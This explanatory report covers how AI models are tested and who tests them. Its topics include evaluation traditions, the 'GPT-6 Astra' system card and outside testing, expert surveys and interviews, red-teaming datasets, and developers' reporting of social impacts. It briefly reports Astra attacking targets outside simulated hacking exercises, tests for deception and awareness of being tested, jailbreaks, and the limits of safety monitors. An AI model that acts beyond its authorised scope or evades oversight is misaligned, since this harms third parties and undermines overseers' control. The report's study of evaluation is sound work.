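# How developers, evaluators and regulators see the testing of AI models

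## What an evaluation regime is and who takes part in it

An evaluation, in artificial intelligence, is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or what effects it has, with a stated method and result. Governments are most concerned with generative models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, which write text and computer code on request and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Companies test these models before releasing them, and so do universities, private laboratories and government institutes. An evaluation regime is the set of laws, agreements, institutions and habits that determines who tests which models, how they test them, and what follows from the results.

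The driving test is a familiar evaluation, in which an examiner watches the learner drive, marks faults against a list and declares a pass or a fail. A benchmark is more rigid. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, much as a national school exam gives every pupil the same paper and marking scheme. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. As with exam papers, the questions in a public benchmark may be seen beforehand, because they can end up in the text on which developers train the next model. Keeping the questions secret avoids this. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has a platform that grades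 models on undisclosed data.

Red teaming means trying to make a model fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. An audit is an independent check of a company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. An auditor of an AI company might check whether staff ran every test promised in the company's safety policy, and could do so without using the model itself.

### What different people mean by "evaluation"

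Practitioners do not keep to these definitions. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) gives the example of "capability evaluation". Developers and regulators use the term for a test of whether a system is safe to deploy, while a business considering the system uses it for a test of whether the system can automate some office task. A high score at finding flaws in software is therefore good news for the business but a warning to the regulator.

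Burden and colleagues went through more than 125 papers on testing AI and sorted them into six traditions, each with its own question.

| Tradition | What the evaluator wants to know | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system scores best on the same tasks | 57% |
| Exploratory | Whether a hunch about how a system works holds up | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | How much of an underlying ability a system has | 12% |
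| Evals | Whether a system does something harmful when pushed | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | What level of safety or reliability engineers can guarantee | 8% |
| Real-world impact | What changes when people use the system in earnest | 3% |

The shares describe the authors' own selection, which favoured recent and varied work, and a few papers count twice. The differences in method matter more. A benchmark usually gives an average, while the safety tests in the "evals" row are meant to find the worst case, so a model can do very well on a benchmark and still fail a safety test badly. A clean result on a safety test doesn't prove much either, because the testers may have missed a flaw. Evaluation has a further meaning for psychologists, who treat a test score as only a clue to a "construct", an abstract ability that nobody can observe directly. OECS, an encyclopedia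 of cognitive science, gives mathematical ability as an example.

Purposes also differ within a single company. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes the builder, who wants to know whether the latest change broke anything, from the user, who wants a ranking, and the scientist, who wants to know where the field stands. If a model drops 20 points on a standard knowledge test after a change of training data, the builder cares about the drop and hardly at all about the score itself. Yet the paper begins with the developer Anthropic's definition of evaluation as an early-warning test for dangerous abilities, which fits none of these three purposes well. The paper also distinguishes risk assessment, which sets out in advance what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm an organisation will accept, from evaluation, which checks whether the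 failure happens, how often and under which conditions.

### One model from training to release

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents the testing in unusual detail. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards.

Testing of Astra began before most of OpenAI's staff could use it. The company first ran alignment evaluations, which check whether a model stays within what its developers and users have authorised, and a bad result could block internal use. After a period of restricted use, Astra became more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Employees also measured the model against the thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. They concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and the lower "High" level in biology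 and chemistry. It scored 56% on one set of 322 virology questions, for which OpenAI had set its warning threshold at 31%, about what a strong human virologist scores.

All of this is first-party evaluation, in which the company that built the model runs the tests and holds the results. The virology questions, though, came from an outside nonprofit, SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks.

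Then came third-party evaluation, by outside bodies to which OpenAI gave early access:

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put Astra into simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.
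- Irregular, a private security laboratory, set it 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Apollo Research, which tests for deception and sabotage, had three days with the model.
- SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology and its refusals.
- Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

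An evaluator's access is what it may see and use, and it affects what the evaluator can find out. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, on two of its three days of testing. Apollo had never had that access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use an older model for comparison when it measured how often Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. At this stage, each tester knows its own findings, OpenAI knows those that testers report to it, and the public has not yet seen any.

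The decision to release the model was OpenAI's. Its staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on that report, and its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. The British institute had tested the model but had no vote. Outsiders can read a summary of the internal report, which omits details that OpenAI judged unsuitable for publication, such as those useful to attackers.

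OpenAI published its safety results for Astra on the day of release, so no outside reader could object beforehand. Its *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points, including that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. It does not mention the British institute's simulated attacks, which appear only in the much longer card. Within three weeks OpenAI had corrected the card's scores on a set of health questions, because of a faulty set-up, and had added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI released the model in stages, first to a limited number of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to its announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*.

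After the launch, an automated system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when the model uses tools, and can pause or end a conversation that looks seriously wrong. In some products the user then sees an explanation, and business customers can arrange to receive alerts. OpenAI concedes that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or step in too late. Outside testers also continue their work. On 28 September the AI Security Institute published its own account of the simulated attacks, reporting that Astra made them more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The system card's summary of the institute's work contains no such comparison.

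### Developers, outside evaluators and government bodies

Three groups take part in an evaluation regime. Developers build models and test them. Those who train models at or near the highest current level of ability are called frontier developers. Outside evaluators work for private firms, nonprofits and universities. Government bodies write rules, run tests, or do both.

The groups see very different information. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps them for a computer simulation, adding customers, funders and the press. Developers see user data and the results of their own red teaming. Customers cannot check a model's abilities, so they rely on published scores, weighed against their own experience. Regulators cannot observe those abilities directly and act on leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and news coverage. The map is a modelling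 device and has no separate place for a body like the British institute, which is part of the state but tests unreleased models itself.

Such bodies make it necessary to distinguish evaluation from regulation. Evaluators find something out about a model, while regulators set binding rules and enforce them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which dates from 2023, only evaluates. It has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It depends on agreement with the companies and cannot compel them. The British government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described AISI's role as helping companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems come into wide use. The American counterpart is a small division of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)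 until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Its task is to assess the safety of new AI, though it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

A tester at AISI is therefore both a government employee and an outside evaluator. SecureBio also had two roles, writing questions that OpenAI used in its own tests and then examining the same model as an outsider. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when the developers they assess also pay them. Burden and colleagues classify testers by motive instead of employer, so anyone who tests AI systems to understand them counts as a researcher, including the staff of companies and regulators.

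This report refers often to four regimes. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate them, among other duties. The Act uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. In the United States, testing is voluntary and rests on agreements between developers and the government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in May 2026. Testing is also voluntary in Britain, where a state institute carries it out. Before a company can offer a generative AI service to the public in China, it must put the service through an assessment and register it, a procedure known as filing (*beian*).

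### What the law leaves open

El Filali and Bedar argue that laws usually require evaluation without explaining how to do it, though their evidence comes only from the EU and the United States. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but offers little guidance on what those protocols are. Burden and colleagues point out that the Act also uses the word "evaluation" in more than one sense. In Article 51 it means measuring how capable a model is, to decide whether extra duties apply, while in Article 55 it is a way to identify risks.

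The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. NIST's voluntary risk framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools but does not specify how much testing is enough. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

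El Filali and Bedar see a reason for this restraint. Methods change so quickly that a detailed rule would soon be out of date, and good practice is still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, says in its introduction that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Official guidance has started with the parts of testing that are easiest to standardise. NIST's draft covers automated benchmarks, and a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results.

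The drawback is that whoever runs the test also makes choices that can change the result. El Filali and Bedar give the example of an AI agent that succeeds at rebooking a flight 70% of the time. If it gets three attempts and any success counts as a pass, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If it must succeed all three times, the chance is 0.7³, or about 34%. Both figures are accurate for the same agent, and a duty simply to "evaluate" does not specify which one a company should report.

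Pass marks raise the same difficulty. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests to help judge whether Astra had reached the Critical level, and the model scored below the threshold on all three. The company chose the thresholds itself, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that each was difficult to set.

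## What the interviews and surveys can and cannot show

The main evidence on attitudes to testing is one survey of 51 experts and seven interview studies of 10 to 26 interviews each. Studies of this kind usually involve about as many people as the 14 outside experts OpenAI consulted on its biology thresholds.

The oldest of the eight studies is the survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, in which Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what leading AI companies should do. The interview studies have narrower subjects. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked policy experts how companies influence American rules on AI. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked people in research, business and policy whether benchmark scores help them make decisions. Two more studies, *Red-Teaming in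 the Public Interest* (2025) and a 2026 study of red-teaming datasets, concern red teaming.

The other three papers are about reporting. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to describe who carried out an audit and under what conditions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers publish about effects such as bias and energy use. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public database of test results.

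| Study | Date | Sample | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 2023 | 51 survey responses | AI companies, academia, civil society, a few others |
| Wei and colleagues | 2024 | 17 interviews | Congressional staff, researchers, think tanks, advocacy groups |
| Hardy and colleagues | 2024 | 19 interviews | Research, product and policy staff |
| Staufer and colleagues | 2025 | 10 interviews, 8 analysed | Outside evaluators, policy researchers, one developer employee, one official |
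| *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* | 2025 | 26 interviews | People who work on red teaming |
| Reuel and colleagues, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | 2025 | 10 interviews | For-profit and non-profit developers, no regulator |
| Study of red-teaming datasets | 2026 | 22 interviews | People who work on red teaming |
| Reuel and colleagues, *Evaluation Cards* | 2026 | 12 interviews | Companies, government, civil society, academia |

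The interviews total 116, but they probably involved fewer separate people. Anka Reuel of Stanford University is an author of four of the eight studies, and most interviewees are anonymous, so a reader cannot tell whether the same person appears twice. The numbers of interviews and participants also differ within some studies. Wei and colleagues spoke to more than 17 people in 17 interviews because one was with a group. *Evaluation Cards* reports ten interviews in its abstract but lists 12 participants.

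### The 2023 survey

Schuett and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, invited 92 experts to take a survey, and 51 (55%) responded. They ran it from 26 April to 8 May 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The survey consisted of 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of mental tasks. They counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the companies trying to build it. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or answered "I don't know". They had to answer 30 statements and could skip the other 20. Half of the respondents took 11 minutes or less.

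For risk assessment before release, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and third-party model audits, 50 of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed in each case that companies should adopt the practice. The remaining answer was neutral on risk assessment, "I don't know" on dangerous capabilities, and mild disagreement on audits. Agreement on red teaming by outsiders was also 98%. Average agreement across all 50 statements was 85%.

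Support fell for some of the more specific practices, though low agreement did not always mean opposition. Of the 39 people who answered, 59% agreed that companies should let researchers from rival labs examine a powerful model before release, while 15% disagreed and 18% did not know. Of 36 respondents, 78% agreed that a company should treat internal use of a model much like a public release and assess the risks first. Only 42% of 38 respondents thought that companies should notify other labs before releasing a powerful model. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to a statement about "enterprise risk management", and the paper suggests that many may never have heard of it.

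The wording explains some of the consensus. The statement on audits was that labs "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". It did not specify who would choose the auditor, what the auditor could see, or what would happen after a bad result, so someone could strongly agree and still oppose any law on audits. The authors acknowledged that abstract wording had probably raised agreement, but they considered this useful because others could work out the details of practices that already had support. They did not ask respondents for their reasons. The survey is therefore good evidence that hardly anyone in this circle opposed outside testing in principle in 2023, but it shows little about the terms on which they would have accepted it.

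Employees of the AI companies agreed with the statements more than outsiders did, with an average rating of 1.54, against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. The authors suggested that people closer to the technology support such practices more. Another explanation is that the authors took some of the statements from what the companies already did or planned to do, so employees were partly endorsing their own employers' plans. Employees were less keen on notifying a state body before release (0.5, against 1.5 among academics and 1.0 in civil society), though the groups were too small for that difference to be statistically significant.

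It is also unclear how many companies the "lab" answers represent. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at a lab and 33 agreed to be named. The named respondents include eleven from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic, but none from OpenAI. The 18 anonymous respondents may make the mix of companies more even, but only the research team can check this.

Twenty-one of the people invited also attended a workshop, where participants raised concerns that the 98% figure does not show. They said that there were no agreed criteria for audits or dangerous-capability tests, that a company might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did too, and that a risk a company disclosed could be used as evidence against it in court.

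### Later surveys

Nobody appears to have asked experts about the same 50 statements again, so there is no direct measure of how opinion has changed. Two later surveys asked about other things. One of them, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), covers beliefs about the dangers of AI. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time. Both results are consistent with general attitudes in 2023, but neither concerns who should test a model or how.

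In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about the value of using studies with human subjects, such as experiments and interviews, to find out whether AI harms people. Respondents broadly agreed that such studies are valuable, though those with technical backgrounds tended to value them less. Several technical interviewees nevertheless criticised their own field for reducing harm to a single score. The 2023 survey had no question about this dispute over which tests are any good. Of the 2026 respondents, 71% were academics, and Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues warn that people who volunteered for an interview were probably already interested in research with human subjects.

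Testing practice has changed more visibly than opinion about it. In 2023 survey respondents were mostly rating proposals, but by 2026 outside bodies were testing GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a survey today, respondents could rate arrangements they have worked under.

### What ten interviews can miss

Suppose 20% of all evaluators think companies should never choose their own testers, and a researcher interviews ten evaluators picked at random. Each interviewee has an 80% chance of not holding this view, so the chance that the researcher finds no one who holds it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

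About a quarter of evaluators could hold a view that nobody mentions in ten interviews. If a quarter did, ten random interviews would still miss it about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), and statisticians usually rule out a possibility only when that figure is below 5%. Positive counts are just as imprecise. If three out of ten people express a view, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

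The chance of missing a view is higher for subgroups because they are smaller. *Evaluation Cards* includes four people who work in government. If half of all such officials held a view, a sample of four would miss it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

These calculations also assume that everyone who holds a view mentions it. In most of these studies, the interviewer had a list of questions and followed up on whatever seemed interesting, so a subject might never come up. If 20% of people hold a view but only half of them mention it, the chance of missing it in ten interviews rises from 11% to 35% (0.9¹⁰).

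The interviewees were not picked at random. Reuel and colleagues recruited all 12 participants for *Evaluation Cards* through their own networks and warn that they may have missed critical voices. Hardy and colleagues approached known experts, advertised on social media and asked interviewees to recommend others. This causes two problems. First, an opinion may be rarer among the people the researchers can reach than in the field. If 20% of all evaluators hold it but only 5% of those within reach do, ten interviews will miss it 60% of the time and twenty will miss it 36% of the time. Second, people who know each other tend to think alike. If ten interviewees were five pairs of like-minded colleagues, the chance of missing the 20% view would be 0.8⁵, or 33%.

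Wei and colleagues recruited their interviewees more carefully than most. They used published lists of AI policy experts as well as referrals, and deliberately invited people with different politics and employers. They defend their sample of 17 by noting that other researchers have reached "saturation", the stage at which further interviews stop producing new themes, with samples as small or smaller. But saturation shows only that the people within reach have no new themes to add, and people who weren't invited might have raised others.

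Interviews are much better at showing that a view exists, and why someone holds it, than at showing how common it is. One person's account can reveal a practice that no document mentions. Wei and colleagues chose interviews for this reason, since most information about industry influence is not public. A good argument from one interviewee is also useful, whether or not the others would agree with it. However, it is a mistake to report a view held by seven of ten interviewees as the view of most evaluators.

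### Who is missing

Few of the interviewees build the most advanced models. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Staufer and colleagues list one person at a large AI lab. The product group in the benchmark study includes a nurse and a venture capitalist. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study with 19 interviews, deliberately chose people who build products on top of other people's models. Such people know a lot about whether a test result is useful to a customer, but they have less reason to know how a frontier developer decides to release a model.

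Even fewer participants are regulators. Wei and colleagues spoke to one congressional staffer and one former staffer, and Staufer and colleagues list a single government participant. Of the four government participants in *Evaluation Cards*, two run tests at agencies that the paper describes as non-regulatory, one leads an evaluation team at a European agency, and one assists a European politician. None of these three studies describes a participant as someone who enforces rules on AI companies. The views they record as the government's come mainly from officials who test models or advise on policy.

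Nearly all the participants live in North America or Europe. Hardy and colleagues interviewed only people in the United States. In *Evaluation Cards*, seven of the 12 participants were in North America, three in Europe and two in Asia, with no country given. Bo and colleagues had a larger group, but 91% of their respondents were in North America or Europe. These studies therefore provide very little evidence about views in China.

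### What interviewees can say

Most of the researchers promised anonymity, which encourages people to speak freely about employers and clients but makes it hard for readers to judge how much weight to give each statement. Staufer and colleagues left two of their ten interviews out of the analysis because the conversations were off the record and they could not confirm attributions in time. They had also promised to share nothing without the interviewee's written approval, so participants could withdraw remarks later. They list no employer for one policy researcher whose interview they did use.

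An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer may be unable to describe an unpublished result or a dispute over access, even anonymously. The studies do not list which participants had signed one. Complaints about access are therefore likely to come from people who are free to complain, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to how often problems occur.

Respondents' jobs may also influence their answers. Schuett and colleagues state that their respondents did not represent the organisations they worked for, but an employee may still repeat the company's position out of habit or caution, or use a confidential interview to criticise it. Researchers can also have ties to the work they study. Reuel and colleagues disclose that some members of the research coalition behind *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, including co-authors, had contributed to models or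 evaluations that the study analysed.

The way interviewers asked their questions also limits what the answers can show. Staufer and colleagues opened their 30-minute interviews by explaining their proposed audit card. Under their interview guide, they were then to tell interviewees who write evaluation reports that such reports tend to leave things out, and ask why. Some agreement that reporting was a problem was therefore to be expected. Wei and colleagues showed participants a table of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. They also invited additions, but a mechanism already in the table was easier to name than one that an interviewee had to think of unaided.

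## How developers see evaluation

Developers test models mainly to make decisions about a product, such as whether to release it or which safeguard to add. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The industry interviewees said that safety evaluations had to inform important decisions. For that purpose they used red teaming, logs of real use and user feedback rather than published benchmarks, although they had built benchmarks themselves.

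There is a good argument for this preference. Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant, and a public benchmark shows that the underlying model gives a biased answer to 3% of prompts. The company can't tell from that figure whether its customers type anything like those prompts, or whether its own filters would catch the answers. A week of the assistant's logs would be more useful. One interviewee complained that nothing in particular follows from a good or bad score on a safety benchmark, except that a company can call its product okay. He thought companies often publicised such benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Another feared that safety benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety, though she also thought they could help outsiders hold developers to account.

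Benchmark builders also get little feedback. One interviewee had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether any developer had adopted it. Five interviewees are too few to represent the industry, but their account fits El Filali and Bedar's distinction between what builders and users want from a test.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) argue in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a company gains from safety research in three ways: a better reputation with customers and recruits, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Testing for dangerous abilities can also lead to more useful products. Testers often give a model extra training or tools to find out what it can do at its best, and the company may learn from this how to make its other models more capable.

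### Deciding what counts as harm

Developers also argue that good tests for many harms do not exist, and the people who make the tests largely agree. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence about the tools available to companies than about the companies.

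Ten of the 22 people reused existing datasets and usually kept the datasets' definitions of harm. One worked with BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm, and found that many of its harmful requests were the same request reworded. People who reused data still chose which requests to include. One selected mostly requests for illegal advice because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious.

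People who wrote their own prompts usually picked categories from published lists. A participant testing for stigma asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people in the United States. Others collected real attempts to trick a chatbot. One fixed 22 categories in advance, which could miss harms nobody expected. Another sorted the conversations into six groups afterwards, which leaves more to the researcher's judgement.

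Participants met hard cases whichever method they used. They were unsure whether a model breaks copyright by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song, or whether instructions for a bomb count as harmful if the bomb would not work. A researcher working abroad struggled to classify prompts about cannabis because the law there differed from the law in his home country. Many participants had another language model make these judgements, since one competition alone had produced more than two million conversations. This saves labour, but the judging model applies its own definition of harm, and one participant found that its scores could change when the same prompt was repeated.

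Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identify three things that the datasets tend to leave out:

- **The setting.** The same answer may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, but most participants wrote prompts with no particular product in mind.
- **Long conversations.** Nineteen of the 22 tested single questions, though a model that refuses a blunt request may comply after several innocent-looking steps.
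- **Particular users.** Participants rarely asked whether a risk was greater for teenagers or older people.

Difficulty explains only some of this, since methods for testing longer conversations exist and three participants used them. Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through a huge number of possible prompts for any that break the model. This approach rewards finding many successful attacks over studying who might get hurt. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

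However, bringing in experts doesn't settle every case. Li and colleagues interviewed someone who had built a mental health benchmark, and he said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. His team held group training sessions and several rounds of labelling to reduce the disagreement. Another interviewee thought such disagreement was worth recording, because people do differ about safety. That may be right, but a company still has to either block an answer or allow it.

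### Testing against a deadline

Developers also argue that they are short of staff and time, and the best evidence on this comes from China. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people there who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They recruited on platforms such as LinkedIn and WeChat and asked early participants to suggest others. The first two interviews were trials, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The sample included testers inside technology companies, staff of outside testing firms and five university researchers. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. The team labelled passages in the transcripts with 266 codes and grouped these into broader themes.

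Interviewees said red teaming usually started after engineers had built the software, and sometimes just before release. A serious finding at that stage can mean expensive rebuilding and a missed launch. Ren and colleagues describe three ways organisations then weaken the testing.

The term "organisational resistance" describes cases in which testers find a serious flaw and the organisation refuses or delays the necessary change. In one project, testers of weather-forecasting software got into the system behind it and paused its sensors. The defending engineers could not fix the weakness, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defenders should win to avoid trouble later.

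"Organisational inertia" means that testers find few problems because of how they work, rather than because the system is safe. Testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the weaknesses those colleagues already expect. A manager told one tester to avoid any attack documented online, saying the engineers would already have fixed it. The tester therefore could not check whether those attacks still worked.

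The third term, "organisational mediocracy", describes organisations that find harms and are willing to act, but remove only the worst of them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single out one company, so her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant. She said that being the safest would mean a worse experience for customers.

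These accounts complicate the argument about resources, because the testers were short of people but their organisations had decided how many to assign. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Automation had not made up for the shortage, because most interviewees found the available tools too inaccurate or poorly suited to their work. The engineer at the e-commerce company also said that managers moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they thought less likely to leave.

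The most striking stories each come from one person, and several concern modest products, such as an app for trying on make-up, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens at frontier developers. In a less bleak account, a company testing a therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to see test users who showed signs of distress. The 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues found near-unanimous support for red teaming, but that is little help in predicting how a manager will react to a result that delays a launch.

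### The cost of publishing a bad result

A company that finds a problem in private can fix it. Once it publishes the finding, journalists and rivals can use it too, and so can lawyers, as participants in the 2023 workshop warned. If one developer reports a poor score for bias and its rival reports nothing, the first may also look worse even though it did more testing, a problem that no single company can solve by being candid.

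Delaney and colleagues list other reasons for keeping safety research private. Details of a safeguard may help attackers defeat it, competitors may copy a useful method, and writing a paper takes time. Developers' policies allow such exceptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to share relevant evaluations publicly while limiting hazardous information and protecting "commercially sensitive information". Few people would object to withholding instructions for a weapon, but the commercial exception is harder to check because only the company knows what it has withheld.

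The same incentives can affect the tests themselves. Failing a test harms a company's reputation, so a company that designs its own tests may prefer ones that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues inferred this from the companies' position and did not document a case. Their inference is still a reason to ask who chose the threshold when a developer reports a pass.

Outsiders often cannot tell why a result is missing from a developer's report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting checklist called STREAM, and found that the reports varied considerably. Developers might have left items out because they did not think them important, or because some practical constraint discouraged them from reporting.

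### What companies report about social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* provides the fullest evidence on what companies publish. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored the reporting on each of seven topics from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant no evaluation of the topic, 1 a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the test properly. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and gave the same score 85% of the time.

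First-party reporting scored an average of 0.77 and third-party reporting 2.64. First-party scores remained lower on six of the seven topics after the researchers adjusted for differences such as organisation type and year. The researchers had no third-party results to compare on the seventh topic, the labour of people who label data and moderate content.

The scoring method explains part of the gap. A company's release report got a zero for every topic it omitted, whereas an outside study of bias apparently did not get a zero for ignoring carbon emissions. In the paper's tables, release reports alone average about 0.56. Leaving out the zeros roughly corrects for this difference in scoring and raises the average to about 1.7. That is still well below 2.64, but it suggests that omitted topics account for about half of the gap and thin reporting for the rest. The outside papers had also passed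 peer review, where a study that didn't describe its method would struggle.

A company with a low score may still have tested its models. Anthropic says in its *voluntary commitments* that it assesses societal impacts such as representation and discrimination, yet its release reports averaged only 1.22 on bias. The scores also don't cover everything a company publishes. Reuel and colleagues left out joint tests with bodies such as AISI and Apollo Research because these dealt with subjects like biosecurity. A developer can therefore score badly and still publish a long system card about dangerous abilities. Anthropic deliberately limits its main risk report to a small number of catastrophic risks.

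The table shows how average scores changed over time. The yearly figures are calculated from the paper's quarterly averages. They cover 17 release reports in 2022, 38 in 2023, 74 in 2024 and 47 in the first nine months of 2025. The last column covers all 186 reports, including ten from before 2022.

| Topic | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Reports with nothing on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
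| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 67% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 65% |
| Environmental cost | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 59% |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 83% |
| Financial cost | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 54% |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 92% |

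Reporting on environmental impact fell the most. The fall in bias reporting was smaller and less steady, and the average recovered to 1.09 among the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the change comes from different developers releasing models in different years, so Reuel and colleagues also compared each developer's reporting with its own earlier reporting. Meta reported its bias tests well for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent model in the study. They found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

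Companies sometimes publish the missing information later. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release, and environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large also came late. By then many customers had already chosen a model.

### Hard to measure, low priority or politically awkward

Reuel and colleagues held ten interviews to learn the reasons for the reporting trends, in September 2025 according to the paper (its appendix adds October). Only five interviewees worked for for-profit companies, and the others came from non-profits, universities and a civil society group. Following the interview guide, interviewers showed participants charts of the trends and asked why they were occurring, so some answers are guesses about other organisations.

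Several interviewees said the work was hard. One company evaluator saw no meaningful tests for most of the seven topics and said designing new ones took an enormous amount of time. Someone at a non-profit said it lacked the research staff. Another company employee pointed out that the environmental effect of a data centre's electricity depends on its location, which some providers of computing power won't disclose.

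Other answers were about priorities. A model designer at an American company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The role of regulation here is one reason some people favour legal duties. Commercial priorities would also explain why companies report most consistently on sensitive content. An academic interviewee said that businesses worry about toxic output because it can embarrass them, but see less danger to their reputation in bias or unequal performance.

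Politics was another reason. The same model designer said that bias got reasonable consideration but was not a current priority, and that "it's something we downplay" in the political climate. An evaluator at another company called the environment a "touchy subject" that companies stayed silent about to avoid looking bad.

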